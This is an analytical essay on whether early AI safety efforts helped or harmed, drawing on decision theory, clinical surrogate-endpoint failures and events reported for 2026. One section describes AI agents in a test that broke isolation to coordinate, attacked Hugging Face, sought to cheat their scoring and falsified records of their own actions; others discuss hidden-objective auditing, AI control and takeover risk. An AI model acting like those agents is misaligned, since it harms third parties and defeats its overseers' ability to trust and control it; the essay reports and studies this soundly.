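One fix is to bet according to the middle of the range. Elga answers that this defeats the purpose, because anyone who thinks the evidence is too vague for an exact probability should also think it too vague for an exact betting price. DiGiovanni rejects averaging for much the same reason.

Another repair is to require anyone who has refused bet A to accept bet B. Grilo (2026) summarises Elga's reply in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, a forum post named after Elga's paper. Sally, who cares only about money, is considering bet B. In one case she has just refused bet A, and in the other she was never offered it. The money at stake and her beliefs about the rain are the same in both cases, so Elga sees no reason why she must accept B in one but not the other. Grilo agrees with Elga and is therefore not worried by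 the unawareness argument.

DiGiovanni has replied to a close relative of Elga's argument, in which someone who can't rank certain options makes a series of trades that leaves them worse off for sure. He says that such a person can choose whichever option avoids the sure loss without going against any of their preferences. The argument assumes that what it is rational to do now can't depend on options a person has already passed up, which DiGiovanni finds much less plausible than his own normative premise. He also cites Bradley and Steele (2014). *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* argues that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make sensible series of choices. A reader named Evan made the same point in a comment on Grilo's post, noting that someone who knows both bets are coming has four options, and that taking both beats taking neither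 whether or not it rains.

This reply saves the $5, but Sally has to let a bet she has already refused affect what she does next. Philosophers disagree about whether that is irrational.

Even if Elga is right, rational people may not have to agree on the expected sign of the warnings. He argues only that each rational person has exact probabilities, and he leaves open whether two rational people with the same evidence could have different ones. If they can, one may put the chance that the warnings helped at 0.55 and another at 0.45. Each would then have a definite expected sign, but the two signs would be opposite, and the evidence wouldn't determine who is right.

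### Did early advocacy change sign?

DiGiovanni supports his empirical premise by arguing that people have often discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project, so we should expect more such discoveries. One of his examples is early warnings about AI. He wrote that raising awareness of the danger "presumably seemed robustly good", but it may have backfired by helping to create AI labs, adding to the hype, and putting ideas about misbehaving AI into the text that models learn from.

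A participant named Ben challenged this example in *AMA*. Ben wanted a clear case of a reversed sign, in which people were confident that something was good and then learned something that made them confident it was bad. Early advocacy didn't seem to qualify. Ben guessed that most of the people involved had estimates that extended well to both sides of zero.

DiGiovanni answered that by "robust" he meant that a verdict doesn't depend on arbitrary assumptions about unknown consequences, not that it is confident. An advocate could be very unsure how much good or harm the warnings would do and still think they were robustly good in expectation. He thinks most early advocates saw their work this way. Ben and DiGiovanni could both be right about what people believed, because someone who puts p at 0.55 knows that the result could easily be −1 and still has a positive expected value. DiGiovanni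 agreed that a confident reversal would be better evidence, and suggested one from animal welfare, in which people who give up beef may switch to smaller animals and many more animals then suffer.

Ben then argued that people had foreseen the danger. By Ben's account, Bostrom coined "attention hazard" in 2011 for the risk that drawing attention to something makes harm more likely. Ben also remembered someone at a 2015 effective altruism conference saying that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did more harm than good for this reason. If so, the advocates knew of the risk and misjudged its size. Ben thought that effective altruists had spent the past decade refining their estimates of known possibilities and had discovered few new ones.

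DiGiovanni replied that many of these were arguably cases of "coarse awareness", where people knew in a general way that their work could backfire but gave this too little weight because they couldn't picture the specific chain of events.

The evidence on both sides is thin. Ben's recollections suggest that some people named the risk, but they don't show how many advocates took it seriously, and DiGiovanni offers no record of what the advocates believed. The idea of coarse awareness also applies too easily, since we can say of almost any underestimated risk that people hadn't pictured it in enough detail. "Attention hazard" is a broad category, but the remark Ben remembers was about a particular organisation and a particular way of doing harm, and it came in the year OpenAI began. If Ben remembers it correctly, at least one person had a more specific picture of the risk.

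Another participant contrasted AI with gunpowder. The alchemists who discovered gunpowder were looking for eternal life and could hardly have imagined modern war, while the people who warned about AI were in a much better position to foresee its consequences.

If Ben is right, the warnings had a definite expected sign and the advocates made an ordinary mistake about it, such as putting p at 0.7 when the evidence supported 0.45. If DiGiovanni is right, the evidence supported only a range for p, and a more careful advocate would not have had a better number.

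### Reversals of opinion and reversals of fact

The total effect of an effort, V₁ − V₀, covers the whole of history, so it can't start out positive and become negative, though the effects so far can. Suppose the warnings at first made developers more careful and lowered the risk by one point, but later inspired a new lab that raised it by three. The effects so far would have been good for some years and then bad, but the total effect on the risk would have been harmful all along.

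A so-called reversed sign is usually a change of opinion, and opinions about the early efforts have moved in both directions. DiGiovanni's example is a project that once looked good and now looks doubtful. Matthews called talk of AI a distraction in 2015 but now praises the people he met. Neither change establishes the actual sign. Showing that the early advocates were wrong about the sign would require showing that the total effect is negative, which nobody can do before the transition is over. DiGiovanni claims only that the warnings may have backfired.

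DiGiovanni's point is that verdicts about such projects change easily when people learn something new. A change of opinion is enough to support this, even if the new opinion is mistaken. But such a change is weak evidence that the warnings had no definite expected sign. Someone who hears bad news and lowers their probability that the warnings helped from exactly 0.55 to exactly 0.45 also changes their verdict, even though they had a definite expected sign both before and after. To show that there was none in 2005, DiGiovanni would have to show that the evidence available then supported 0.55 no better than 0.45, and later changes of opinion can't settle that.

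If the transition goes well and historians credit the warnings, opinion will swing back. DiGiovanni could then count two reversals in support of his view, even though the early advocates would have been right about the sign all along.

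## When an early indicator is evidence about the final result

An indicator is something people can observe now and take as a sign of how the transition will end. For example, someone might defend the early safety efforts by pointing out that several governments now have institutes that test AI models for dangerous abilities. This is evidence that the efforts helped only if such institutes were more likely to exist in a world where the efforts helped than in one where they did harm.

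The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety institutes would exist with probability 0.9 if the efforts had helped and 0.8 if they had harmed. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. To use it, we write our earlier opinion as odds and multiply:

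odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Someone who thought help and harm equally likely starts with odds of 1 to 1 and ends with 1.125 to 1, or about a 53% probability that the efforts helped (1.125 / 2.125). The institutes barely change the probability because they would probably exist even if the efforts had done harm. If the warnings set off a dangerous race, frightened governments would have had good reason to test the results. Someone persuaded by this argument might swap the two numbers, which would lower the probability to 47%.

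A useful indicator must be markedly more probable under one final result than under the other. It doesn't have to be probable in itself.

| Probability if the efforts helped | Probability if they harmed | Likelihood ratio | An even probability becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 75% |
| 0.09 | 0.01 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 20% |

Suppose an indicator has a 0.09 probability of appearing if the efforts helped and a 0.01 probability if they did not. It will most likely never appear, even if the efforts helped, but if it did, it would be strong evidence that they helped.

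Weak indicators can add up to substantial evidence if they are independent. Ten independent observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would turn even odds into about 3.2 to 1, a probability of 76%. The usual indicators are far from independent. Public alarm about AI leads governments to found institutes, newspapers to cover the subject and universities to hire people who study it. Once we know about the alarm, each of its consequences adds little evidence, so multiplying ten ratios mostly counts the same evidence ten times.

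### The arrhythmia trial

Doctors have a lot of experience with misleading indicators. A surrogate endpoint is an early measurement, such as blood pressure or the size of a tumour, that stands in for the result patients care about, such as survival. Trials that use surrogate endpoints can be shorter and smaller.

*Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) describes a classic failure of an early indicator. An irregular heartbeat that starts in the heart's lower chambers is associated with an almost fourfold increase in the risk of dying from heart trouble, so doctors expected that suppressing it after a heart attack would save lives. Three new drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed it effectively. The US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with life-threatening or severe symptoms, and eventually more than 200,000 Americans a year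 took them, although no trial had tested whether they made patients live longer.

That trial was the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began enrolling patients in 1987. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)* explains that patients first took a drug openly, and only those whose extra beats it suppressed went on to the main stage. The investigators then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew which. In April 1989 the investigators stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many of the patients taking them were dying. Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* gives the final death count for these two drugs, after an average of ten months.

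| | Patients | Deaths | Share who died | Deaths from arrhythmia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encainide or flecainide | 755 | 63 | 8.3% | 43 |
| Placebo | 743 | 26 | 3.5% | 16 |

The drugs improved the indicator but more than doubled the death rate. Most of the extra deaths came from disturbed heart rhythm, which the drugs were supposed to prevent.

Patients with fewer extra beats tend to live longer, and from this the doctors wrongly concluded that drugs that suppress the beats would save lives. As Fleming and DeMets put it, "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Counting the beats helps to predict which patients will die, but suppressing the beats is evidence that a drug saves lives only if life-saving drugs are more likely than deadly ones to do it. Encainide and flecainide suppressed the beats and killed people.

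They think the most likely reason for such failures is that the treatment also affects survival in ways the measurement doesn't capture. In a review of 50 trials of cholesterol-lowering diets and drugs, on average, cholesterol fell by 10% and deaths from coronary heart disease by 9%, but deaths from other causes rose by 24% and total deaths by 1%. In a later trial, the drug simvastatin lowered cholesterol by 25% and total deaths by 30%. Lower cholesterol was therefore a misleading indicator of survival for the earlier treatments as a group, but a good one for simvastatin.

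Similarly, an AI training method can make chatbots better behaved but, as a side effect, attract investment that leaves less time to prepare. The chatbots' behaviour may reflect some of the risk that the method removes (s), but it doesn't reflect the risk added by the lost time (h × t), so it will look good whichever is larger.

### Prentice's criterion

In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, Prentice (1989) proposed a strict definition. A measurement is a valid surrogate if a test of whether the treatment affects the measurement is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true endpoint.

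To make this usable, Prentice turned it into a condition on death rates. Let M be everything the surrogate has shown about a patient so far, and x the treatment. Let λ(M, x) be the death rate at some moment of the trial among patients with history M who receive treatment x. The condition is that, at every moment and for every treatment in the trial,

λ(M, x) = λ(M)

Once we know a patient's measurements, learning which treatment they received must not change our estimate of their risk of dying. The measurements must also predict death to some extent, since otherwise a change in them would not be evidence about that risk.

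The arrhythmia drugs fail the test. If a patient's risk of death depended only on the extra beats, and fewer beats meant less risk, patients on the drugs should have died less often than those on placebo. They died more often, so the drugs must have changed the risk in some way other than by reducing the extra beats.

Prentice explains that testing the condition requires data on both the surrogate and the true endpoint, as well as a biological argument, but he was "somewhat pessimistic" about the idea of surrogate endpoints. *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020) adds that validating a surrogate takes an analysis of many completed trials. Blood pressure has met this standard for drugs that lower it. Tumour shrinkage was a weaker surrogate for checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that help the immune system attack tumours. Across 24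 trials, the correlation between a drug's effect on shrinkage and its effect on survival was only 0.57. A surrogate that works for one drug may fail for another, even in the same class.

Nobody can run this check on an indicator for the early AI safety efforts. We would need to see how the transition ended in several worlds with the same readings on the indicator, some with the efforts and some without. We have only one world, which had the efforts, and its transition isn't over. Earlier technologies, such as nuclear weapons, offer finished histories, but a surrogate that works for one drug can fail for another in the same class, so we have little reason to assume that an indicator that worked for nuclear weapons would also work for AI.

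The criterion can still rule out some indicators. An indicator can't substitute for the final result if we know of a way the effort could affect the result without affecting the indicator. Many early safety efforts could have done this by speeding up AI development. For example, the warnings that drew some people into safety research also drew engineers into building more powerful models, and a count of safety researchers leaves those engineers out.

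### Why refusing to judge is not neutral

An indicator can fail Prentice's criterion, which tests whether a measurement can replace the final result, and still be evidence about that result. For example, an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a probability of 50% to 67%. Even Fleming and DeMets accept surrogates in small early trials, where researchers are deciding whether to test a drug in a large one.

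People who would rather say nothing until the transition is over also face a problem, because a rational estimate today already equals the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (Metodiev, Marsman and colleagues, 2025) works through an example that we can restate with a coin. The coin is either fair or has an unknown bias, with every possible bias equally likely, and the two hypotheses start out equally probable. Five heads in a row have probability 1/32 if the coin is fair and 1/6 if it has an unknown bias, so after seeing them, the odds in favor of bias are 16 to 3, a probability of about 84%.

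The next toss has an 80% chance of being heads, which would raise the probability of bias to 90%, and a 20% chance of being tails, which would lower it to 60%. The weighted average is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 60% = 84%, the same as our current estimate. The next toss will probably strengthen the case for bias, but we can't raise our estimate in advance, because tails, though less likely, would lower it by much more than heads would raise it.

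The same applies to the safety institutes. In the invented example, the probability that the early efforts helped starts at 50%. There is an 85% chance that governments will set up the institutes, which would raise that probability to 53%, and a 15% chance that they won't, which would lower it to 33%. Weighted by their chances, the two results average 50%. A defender of the early efforts could therefore have correctly predicted a long run of mildly good news without having any reason to be more confident at the start.

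Someone who says it is too early to judge, but expects the final evidence to leave them, on average, 70% confident that the efforts helped, should therefore be 70% confident now. In practice, a donor who turns down a project like the early ones because the results aren't in makes the same choice as one who thinks such projects do no good.

The averaging rule has exceptions. Philosophers call a version of it Reflection, following Bas van Fraassen, and *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) describes cases in which following it would be silly. In one, a person is about to take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. Knowing this gives them no reason to believe now that they can fly. In another, an agnostic expects that a few years in a certain philosophy department would make them believe in God, which is no evidence that God exists. Briggs concludes that the rule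 applies only to people who are certain that they will respond rationally to true evidence, though people who are nearly certain should come close to following it. A researcher who joins an AI company may similarly expect to think better of AI companies in five years. That expectation should affect today's estimate only if the change would come from good evidence seen on the inside, rather than from the salary and the friends.

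The rule also doesn't supply the estimate. Someone who follows DiGiovanni and represents the evidence by a range from 0.3 to 0.7 can apply the rule to every probability in that range without narrowing it. The argument works against people who have an opinion and decline to state it until the results are known, but has much less force against people who think the present evidence doesn't support any particular number.

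### How firm an even probability is

Two people can both think a conclusion is 50% likely even though one has much more evidence than the other. The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished probability from weight in *The Weight of Arguments*, a chapter of his 1921 book on probability. The probability of a conclusion depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while its weight depends on how much relevant evidence there is compared with what we don't know. New evidence can raise, lower or not change the probability, but in Keynes's view it always adds weight. He wasn't sure how much this distinction mattered, and thought we can compare the weights of two arguments only in some cases.

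The philosopher Brian Skyrms later proposed resiliency, a measure of how stable a probability is, in *Resiliency, propensities, and causal necessity* (1977). The EA Forum's *Credal resilience* illustrates the idea with two coins. Someone has tossed coin A thousands of times and found it fair, but knows nothing about coin B, which may be biased either way. For both coins, their probability of heads on the next toss is 50%.

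Suppose each coin now lands heads four times in a row. If coin A had landed heads 5,000 times in 10,000 earlier tosses, its probability of landing heads again rises to about 50.02%. If every bias was equally likely for coin B before these four tosses, its probability rises to 5/6, or about 83%.

A 50% probability that the early safety efforts helped is much more like the 50% for coin B. It would be like the 50% for coin A if we had watched a hundred similar civilisations go through the transition and found that early warnings had helped in half of them. A new institute or scandal would then give us little reason to change our minds. As things are, one good piece of evidence could move us from 50% to 95% or 5%. That requires an indicator with a likelihood ratio of 19, such as one with probability 0.95 if the efforts helped and 0.05 if they did harm.

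The difference affects what a donor should do. Suppose again that a round of warnings is worth +1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, with a 50% probability of each. Its expected value is zero, however firm the probability is. Now suppose the donor can wait for evidence that will move the probability to either 95% or 5%. At 95%, the warnings are worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so the donor pays for them. At 5%, the donor keeps the money and gets zero. The two cases are equally likely, so waiting is worth 0.45 on average. If the 50% is so firm that no evidence will move it before the decision, waiting is worth nothing.

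*Credal resilience* makes the same general point, that information is usually worth more when a probability is less resilient. But in the case of AI, the most informative evidence may arrive only when the transition is nearly over and a warning is no longer useful. A donor may therefore have to act on a 50% probability that new evidence could easily change, because a more resilient estimate will come too late.

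An interim verdict should therefore come with some account of how easily it could change.

### Choosing when to announce a verdict

Writers who judge the early efforts usually choose when to judge them. Medical statisticians have studied a similar problem in trials. Researchers commonly say a treatment works if a difference at least as large as the one they see would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the treatment does nothing and they test once, they have a 5% chance of a false positive. If they test repeatedly as the data come in and stop as soon as a result meets that threshold, a false positive is more likely.

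Testing accumulating data five times at the 5% significance level gives a 14% chance of a false positive, according to Wetterslev, Jakobsen and Gluud (2017), in *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*. The chance rises to 25% with twenty tests and 37% with a hundred, and with unlimited tests a false positive is eventually certain. Skovlund (1998), in *Interim Analyses of Survival Data in Cancer Clinical Trials*, simulated 10,000 trials and also found about 14% for five tests. Five separate experiments would give a higher chance, 23%, because they would not share data, whereas each repeated test includes the patients from the earlier ones.

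The standard remedy is to fix the number of tests in advance and use a stricter significance threshold for each. One method Skovlund describes replaces the 5% threshold with 1.6% at all five tests. Another sets it at 0.0005% for the first test and relaxes it to about 4% for the last, so only an overwhelming early result can stop the trial. Skovlund prefers the second method for survival data, partly because a treatment that looks worse in the first months sometimes turns out better in the long run.

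Early verdicts are often right. Skovlund reviewed a trial of tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug, in which 22 patients on the drug had relapsed after four years, against 34 in a slightly smaller group without it. The 1.6% method, which allows 2.2% when there are only three tests, would have stopped the trial at that point. After seven years, 53 patients on the drug and 88 without it had relapsed, so the early verdict was right.

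A premature verdict can also stop people from looking for better evidence. Wetterslev and colleagues give the example of cooling patients in a coma after cardiac arrest. Four trials together suggested that cooling them to 33 or 34°C cut deaths by 17%, a result that barely reached the 5% threshold for statistical significance. International guidelines recommended cooling for ten years, during which nobody ran another randomised trial comparing it with no cooling in these patients. A large trial then compared 33°C with 36°C and found no clear benefit from the lower temperature. With its results added, a reduction as large as 17% looked very unlikely.

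Someone who keeps a running probability that the efforts helped, and updates it correctly on everything they see, is much less exposed to this problem. By the averaging rule, a probability that starts at 50% reaches 95% at most 53% of the time, and it is wrong in one in twenty of those cases. So if the efforts did harm, someone who starts at 50% has at most a 1 in 19 chance of ever becoming 95% sure that the efforts helped, however often they look.

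Readers, however, see only the verdicts that people chose to publish. Suppose that on any given date the news about AI looks favourable to the early efforts with probability 0.6 if they helped and 0.3 if they harmed. If a writer promised years ago to report on a fixed date and now reports good news, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a reader who gave a 50% chance that the efforts helped should move to 67%. Another writer checks on up to five dates and publishes the first time the news is good. If the news on each date is independent, that writer will publish a favourable verdict with probability 0.99 if the efforts helped and 0.83 if they harmed. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.19, and a reader who knows how the writer chose the date should move from 50% to 54%.

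## What the record up to December 2026 supports

By the end of 2026, people who judged the early AI safety efforts had reached three interim verdicts. Some thought the efforts had done harm, some thought they had helped, and others thought AI would have developed in much the same way without them.

### The case for harm

The most detailed case for harm is about the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. Critics call them moderate accelerationists because they said they put safety first but repeatedly did things that sped AI up. Much of the evidence comes from Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

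One of these researchers was Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive. His team had tried RLHF on simple tasks, such as teaching a simulated figure to do backflips, and he wanted to use it on a language model good enough to discuss human values. After GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, he argued that the company should scale up its language models as fast as possible but not release them immediately, because a lead over less careful competitors would give it time to make the models safe. He wanted to train GPT-3 on ten thousand of Nvidia's most powerful chips, when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. In January 2020 he and three other future founders of Anthropic, with colleagues at OpenAI, published a paper on scaling laws, which describe how a language model improves as it gets more data, computing power and parameters. Critics say the paper drew competitors' attention to the fastest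 way to make progress.

The critics guess that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Hao's reporting gives this some support. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but the company's leaders wouldn't pool its computing power to train one giant model until ChatGPT alarmed them. Hao concludes that nobody else in Silicon Valley put huge sums into scaling before then.

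Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT sped up powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critics' figure of a few years is for how much OpenAI's existence sped up the arrival of chatbots. A defender of Anthropic replied to the critics that a company starting three years later would have had better chips, so it could have caught up quickly and reached powerful AI much less than three years late. One of the critics answered that the AI boom had made chips improve faster, and admitted to having no sound way to model the result.

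The case for harm also depends on the benefits being small. The critics see no safety progress at Anthropic, or before it, that could make up for the lost time, and they doubt that anybody can keep a very powerful AI under control for long. The defender replied that this view assumes the labs' practical alignment work is very unlikely to succeed, while theoretical work unconnected with today's models has a good chance. The critics pointed out that people as different as Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, a critic of large language models, share their doubts about the labs. Both sides agreed that the question dividing them is whether the labs' practical work can succeed.

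Extra years reduce the risk only if somebody uses them well, so pessimism about the labs is not enough to show harm. Anyone who thinks a powerful AI is impossible to control can claim harm only by assuming that people would have used those years to agree not to build one. The critics think such an agreement is possible, though not easy, so their verdict depends on a political forecast as well as a technical one.

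### The case for help

When Matthews wrote that he had been wrong about the AI people, several readers replied with lists of what those people had achieved. The lists include more and better-staffed government institutes, independent evaluators of AI models and their risks (such as the non-profit METR), and programmes that train people to work on AI safety. One reader added AI control, which Redwood Research pioneered, and suspected that it would not have developed the same way without Redwood.

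Defenders of Anthropic also object to the baseline its critics use. If Anthropic had never existed, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would still have been building powerful AI. The defenders doubt that those companies would then have worked as closely with the UK's AI Security Institute, or that safety researchers could expect as much money. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which one of Matthews's readers put at roughly $37.8 billion. Some of this would probably go to causes such as global health, so it could do good even if it did nothing for AI safety.

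Another reader objected that everything on the lists is an intermediate step. An institute or a training programme is valuable if it eventually makes AI less dangerous, and the lists don't show that any of them has. The reply was that AI had not yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That reply has been less convincing since July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Although the break-in was not a disaster, good safeguards would have prevented it.

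In at least one recent case, a safeguard may have changed what a company did. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company called critical. OpenAI has a preparedness framework for this kind of decision, and people worried about AI had long asked for limits to be set in advance. But in July OpenAI had split up the team most closely associated with the framework, though Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) reports that the company denies having disbanded it. OpenAI hasn't said who made the August decision. Its agents had just attacked another company, so it would also have had ordinary legal and commercial reasons to be careful.

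### The case that little changed

One of Matthews's readers, who admitted knowing little about what safety researchers do, thought the world would look much the same without them. The reader argued that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made people afraid of intelligent machines, and that recent progress in AI might have led the Pope and the United Nations to issue the same warnings anyway. Australia is setting up an AI safety institute, but its government mostly talks about deepfake pornography and jobs, which suggested to the reader that campaigners for an institute weren't the reason for it.

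The same reader argued that companies have commercial reasons to do safety research, since customers want a reliable, understandable product. This is plausible for faults that customers notice. Microsoft had a commercial reason to fix a chatbot that insulted its users, and it did so without needing warnings about extinction. The argument is less plausible for a model that behaves well with customers but would misbehave if it had a chance to escape, because customers would never see the problem.

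Other readers replied that interpretability tools can already find some hidden problems, citing an exercise in which four teams tried to discover an objective that researchers had hidden in a model. The teams that succeeded had access to the model's parameters and training data, and the team that could only question the model failed. The sceptical reader found the exercise artificial and compared it to killing cancer cells in a dish. Even if the tools work, companies might have developed them without the early safety efforts, so the exercise is better evidence that interpretability is useful than that those efforts produced it.

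Hao's account of how reluctant Google and others were to spend money on large models suggests that the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic did change the course of AI, for better or worse. It is evidence against the view that companies would have done everything anyway, in which case the early efforts would deserve little credit or blame.

### Being right about AI and improving it

Matthews now trusts the people he met in 2015 partly because they are good at forecasting. He mentions Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who made very accurate predictions at the end of 2024 about AI in 2025. Their main mistake was underestimating how much money AI companies would earn. The reader who thinks little changed also accepts that the safety community was right about AI's progress, but calls the community's effect on the risk a different debate.

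Powerful AI seems to be coming as early as the founders of Anthropic expected, but that is no evidence that they made its arrival safer. A forecast can come true partly because people act on it, as when a prediction that a bank will collapse starts a run on the bank. The founders predicted that larger language models would be much better, and then they built larger ones. They were right about how models improve with size, but they also helped decide when those models would arrive.

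Good forecasts do rule out one way of failing, spending a career on a technology that never matters. They also suggest that the forecasters understand AI, and people who understand a technology are better placed to steer it. But to steer it, they must also predict the effects of their own actions, and their record on that looks worse. Amodei hoped that scaling quickly would give OpenAI a lead and time to make its models safe. Instead, GPT-3 and ChatGPT led Google, Meta and several Chinese companies to build large models too, and Amodei left to found a competitor. Christiano expected some of the research that followed RLHF to work on much smaller models than it turned out to need. These are only two cases, and people remember mistakes better than plans that worked.

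### Six facts from 2026

Some events and statements from 2026 might help us choose between the three verdicts.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's November estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic. METR's staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attribute about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how they analyse benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if they include other labs' models. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

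Some readers found this alarming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems by themselves, less than a year away. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the company has already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment. A few days before the post, Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

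The assessment measures how fast AI is improving now, but whether the early efforts helped or harmed depends on how fast it would be improving without them. A speed-up like this was somewhat more likely to arrive by 2026 if the efforts brought AI forward by years rather than days, so it is slight evidence that they did harm. But AI would probably have started to speed up its own development at some point, no matter who built it.

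*The break-in at Hugging Face.* In July OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit software weaknesses. It meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 then attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test would score them. Many had received tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and were looking for ways to cheat. Some also worked out how to falsify records of their own actions.

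This was a failure of alignment as well as security, because the agents recognised that the attack was outside their tasks and joined in anyway. It would have been a little less likely if early alignment research had produced strong safeguards. But it mostly shows that AI is dangerous, and that alone is weak evidence about whether early safety efforts raised or lowered the risk.

After the break-in, OpenAI let Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research into its offices for a total of six days. They received over a thousand unredacted records of what the agents did and thought. Anthropic also gave METR internal data for its study of the speed-up. METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible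 that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

If the early efforts had changed little, a government agency or a security company might still have investigated the break-in. It is less likely that independent researchers would have been ready to study the agents' motives, or that two competing companies would have given them access. Defenders of the early efforts list METR and Redwood among the achievements. The investigations are therefore good evidence that the efforts changed something, but weaker evidence that the change was for the better, because efforts that set off a dangerous race could also have produced good investigators.

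The companies also kept some control over what the investigators could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Some of Anthropic's founders had published the scaling laws in 2020 despite a similar danger, so the redactions could be a sign that the company has become more careful, but they could equally be meant to protect trade secrets. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions about OpenAI, but admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in again affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

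*The White House Accord.* On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a voluntary safety agreement. The companies have since promised to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that there is no penalty for missing the deadlines.

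The Accord is consistent with all three verdicts. A government could want auditors because safety researchers had spent years explaining how outside checks might work, because a race between AI companies had become frightening, or simply because agents had just broken into another company. Nobody will know for some time whether the auditors are any good.

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI says that they broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests. Korbak says that talking to METR was his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated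 with it.

If OpenAI's account is right, the dismissals are almost no evidence about the early efforts, since any company might fire people for breaking such rules. The dismissals are some evidence that those efforts did harm if the researchers' account is right, because one argument for founding or joining a lab was that people who cared about safety would have influence inside it. OpenAI hasn't published enough detail for outsiders to tell which account is right.

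In November Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026, *Driverless*) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person could no more stop them than stop the US military. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*), Christiano puts the risk for the next year alone at about 10% and wants the labs to stop working on better algorithms immediately.

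Christiano can consistently believe that AI is very dangerous and that his early work on RLHF made it slightly less dangerous, so his warning need not be an admission that RLHF was a mistake. It is still modest evidence that the benefits were smaller than he hoped. He had defended RLHF as a first step towards solving harder alignment problems, and if that research had gone very well, he would probably be less worried now.

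The table gives a rough judgement of how probable each fact was under each verdict. Readers who disagree can put in their own numbers.

| Fact | If the efforts helped | If they harmed | If they changed little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic let outsiders investigate | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
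| Six companies promised to hire outside auditors | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Christiano warned of a takeover within three years | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

### Which facts discriminate

Only the outside investigations give much evidence for one verdict over another. Compared with a world where the efforts changed little, the investigations are three times as probable if the efforts helped and twice as probable if the efforts did harm. No fact in the table favors help over harm, or harm over help, by a likelihood ratio above 1.5.

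If we start by treating the three verdicts as equally likely and multiply the numbers for all six facts, the probabilities become 34% for help, 55% for harm and 11% for little effect. But this counts some evidence twice. Christiano was presumably reacting to developments such as the speed-up and the break-in, so his warning adds little once we know about them. The dismissals are also connected with the break-in, if Korbak is right about why he was dismissed. If we leave out the warning and the dismissals, help and harm are exactly equal at 43% each, with 14% for little effect.

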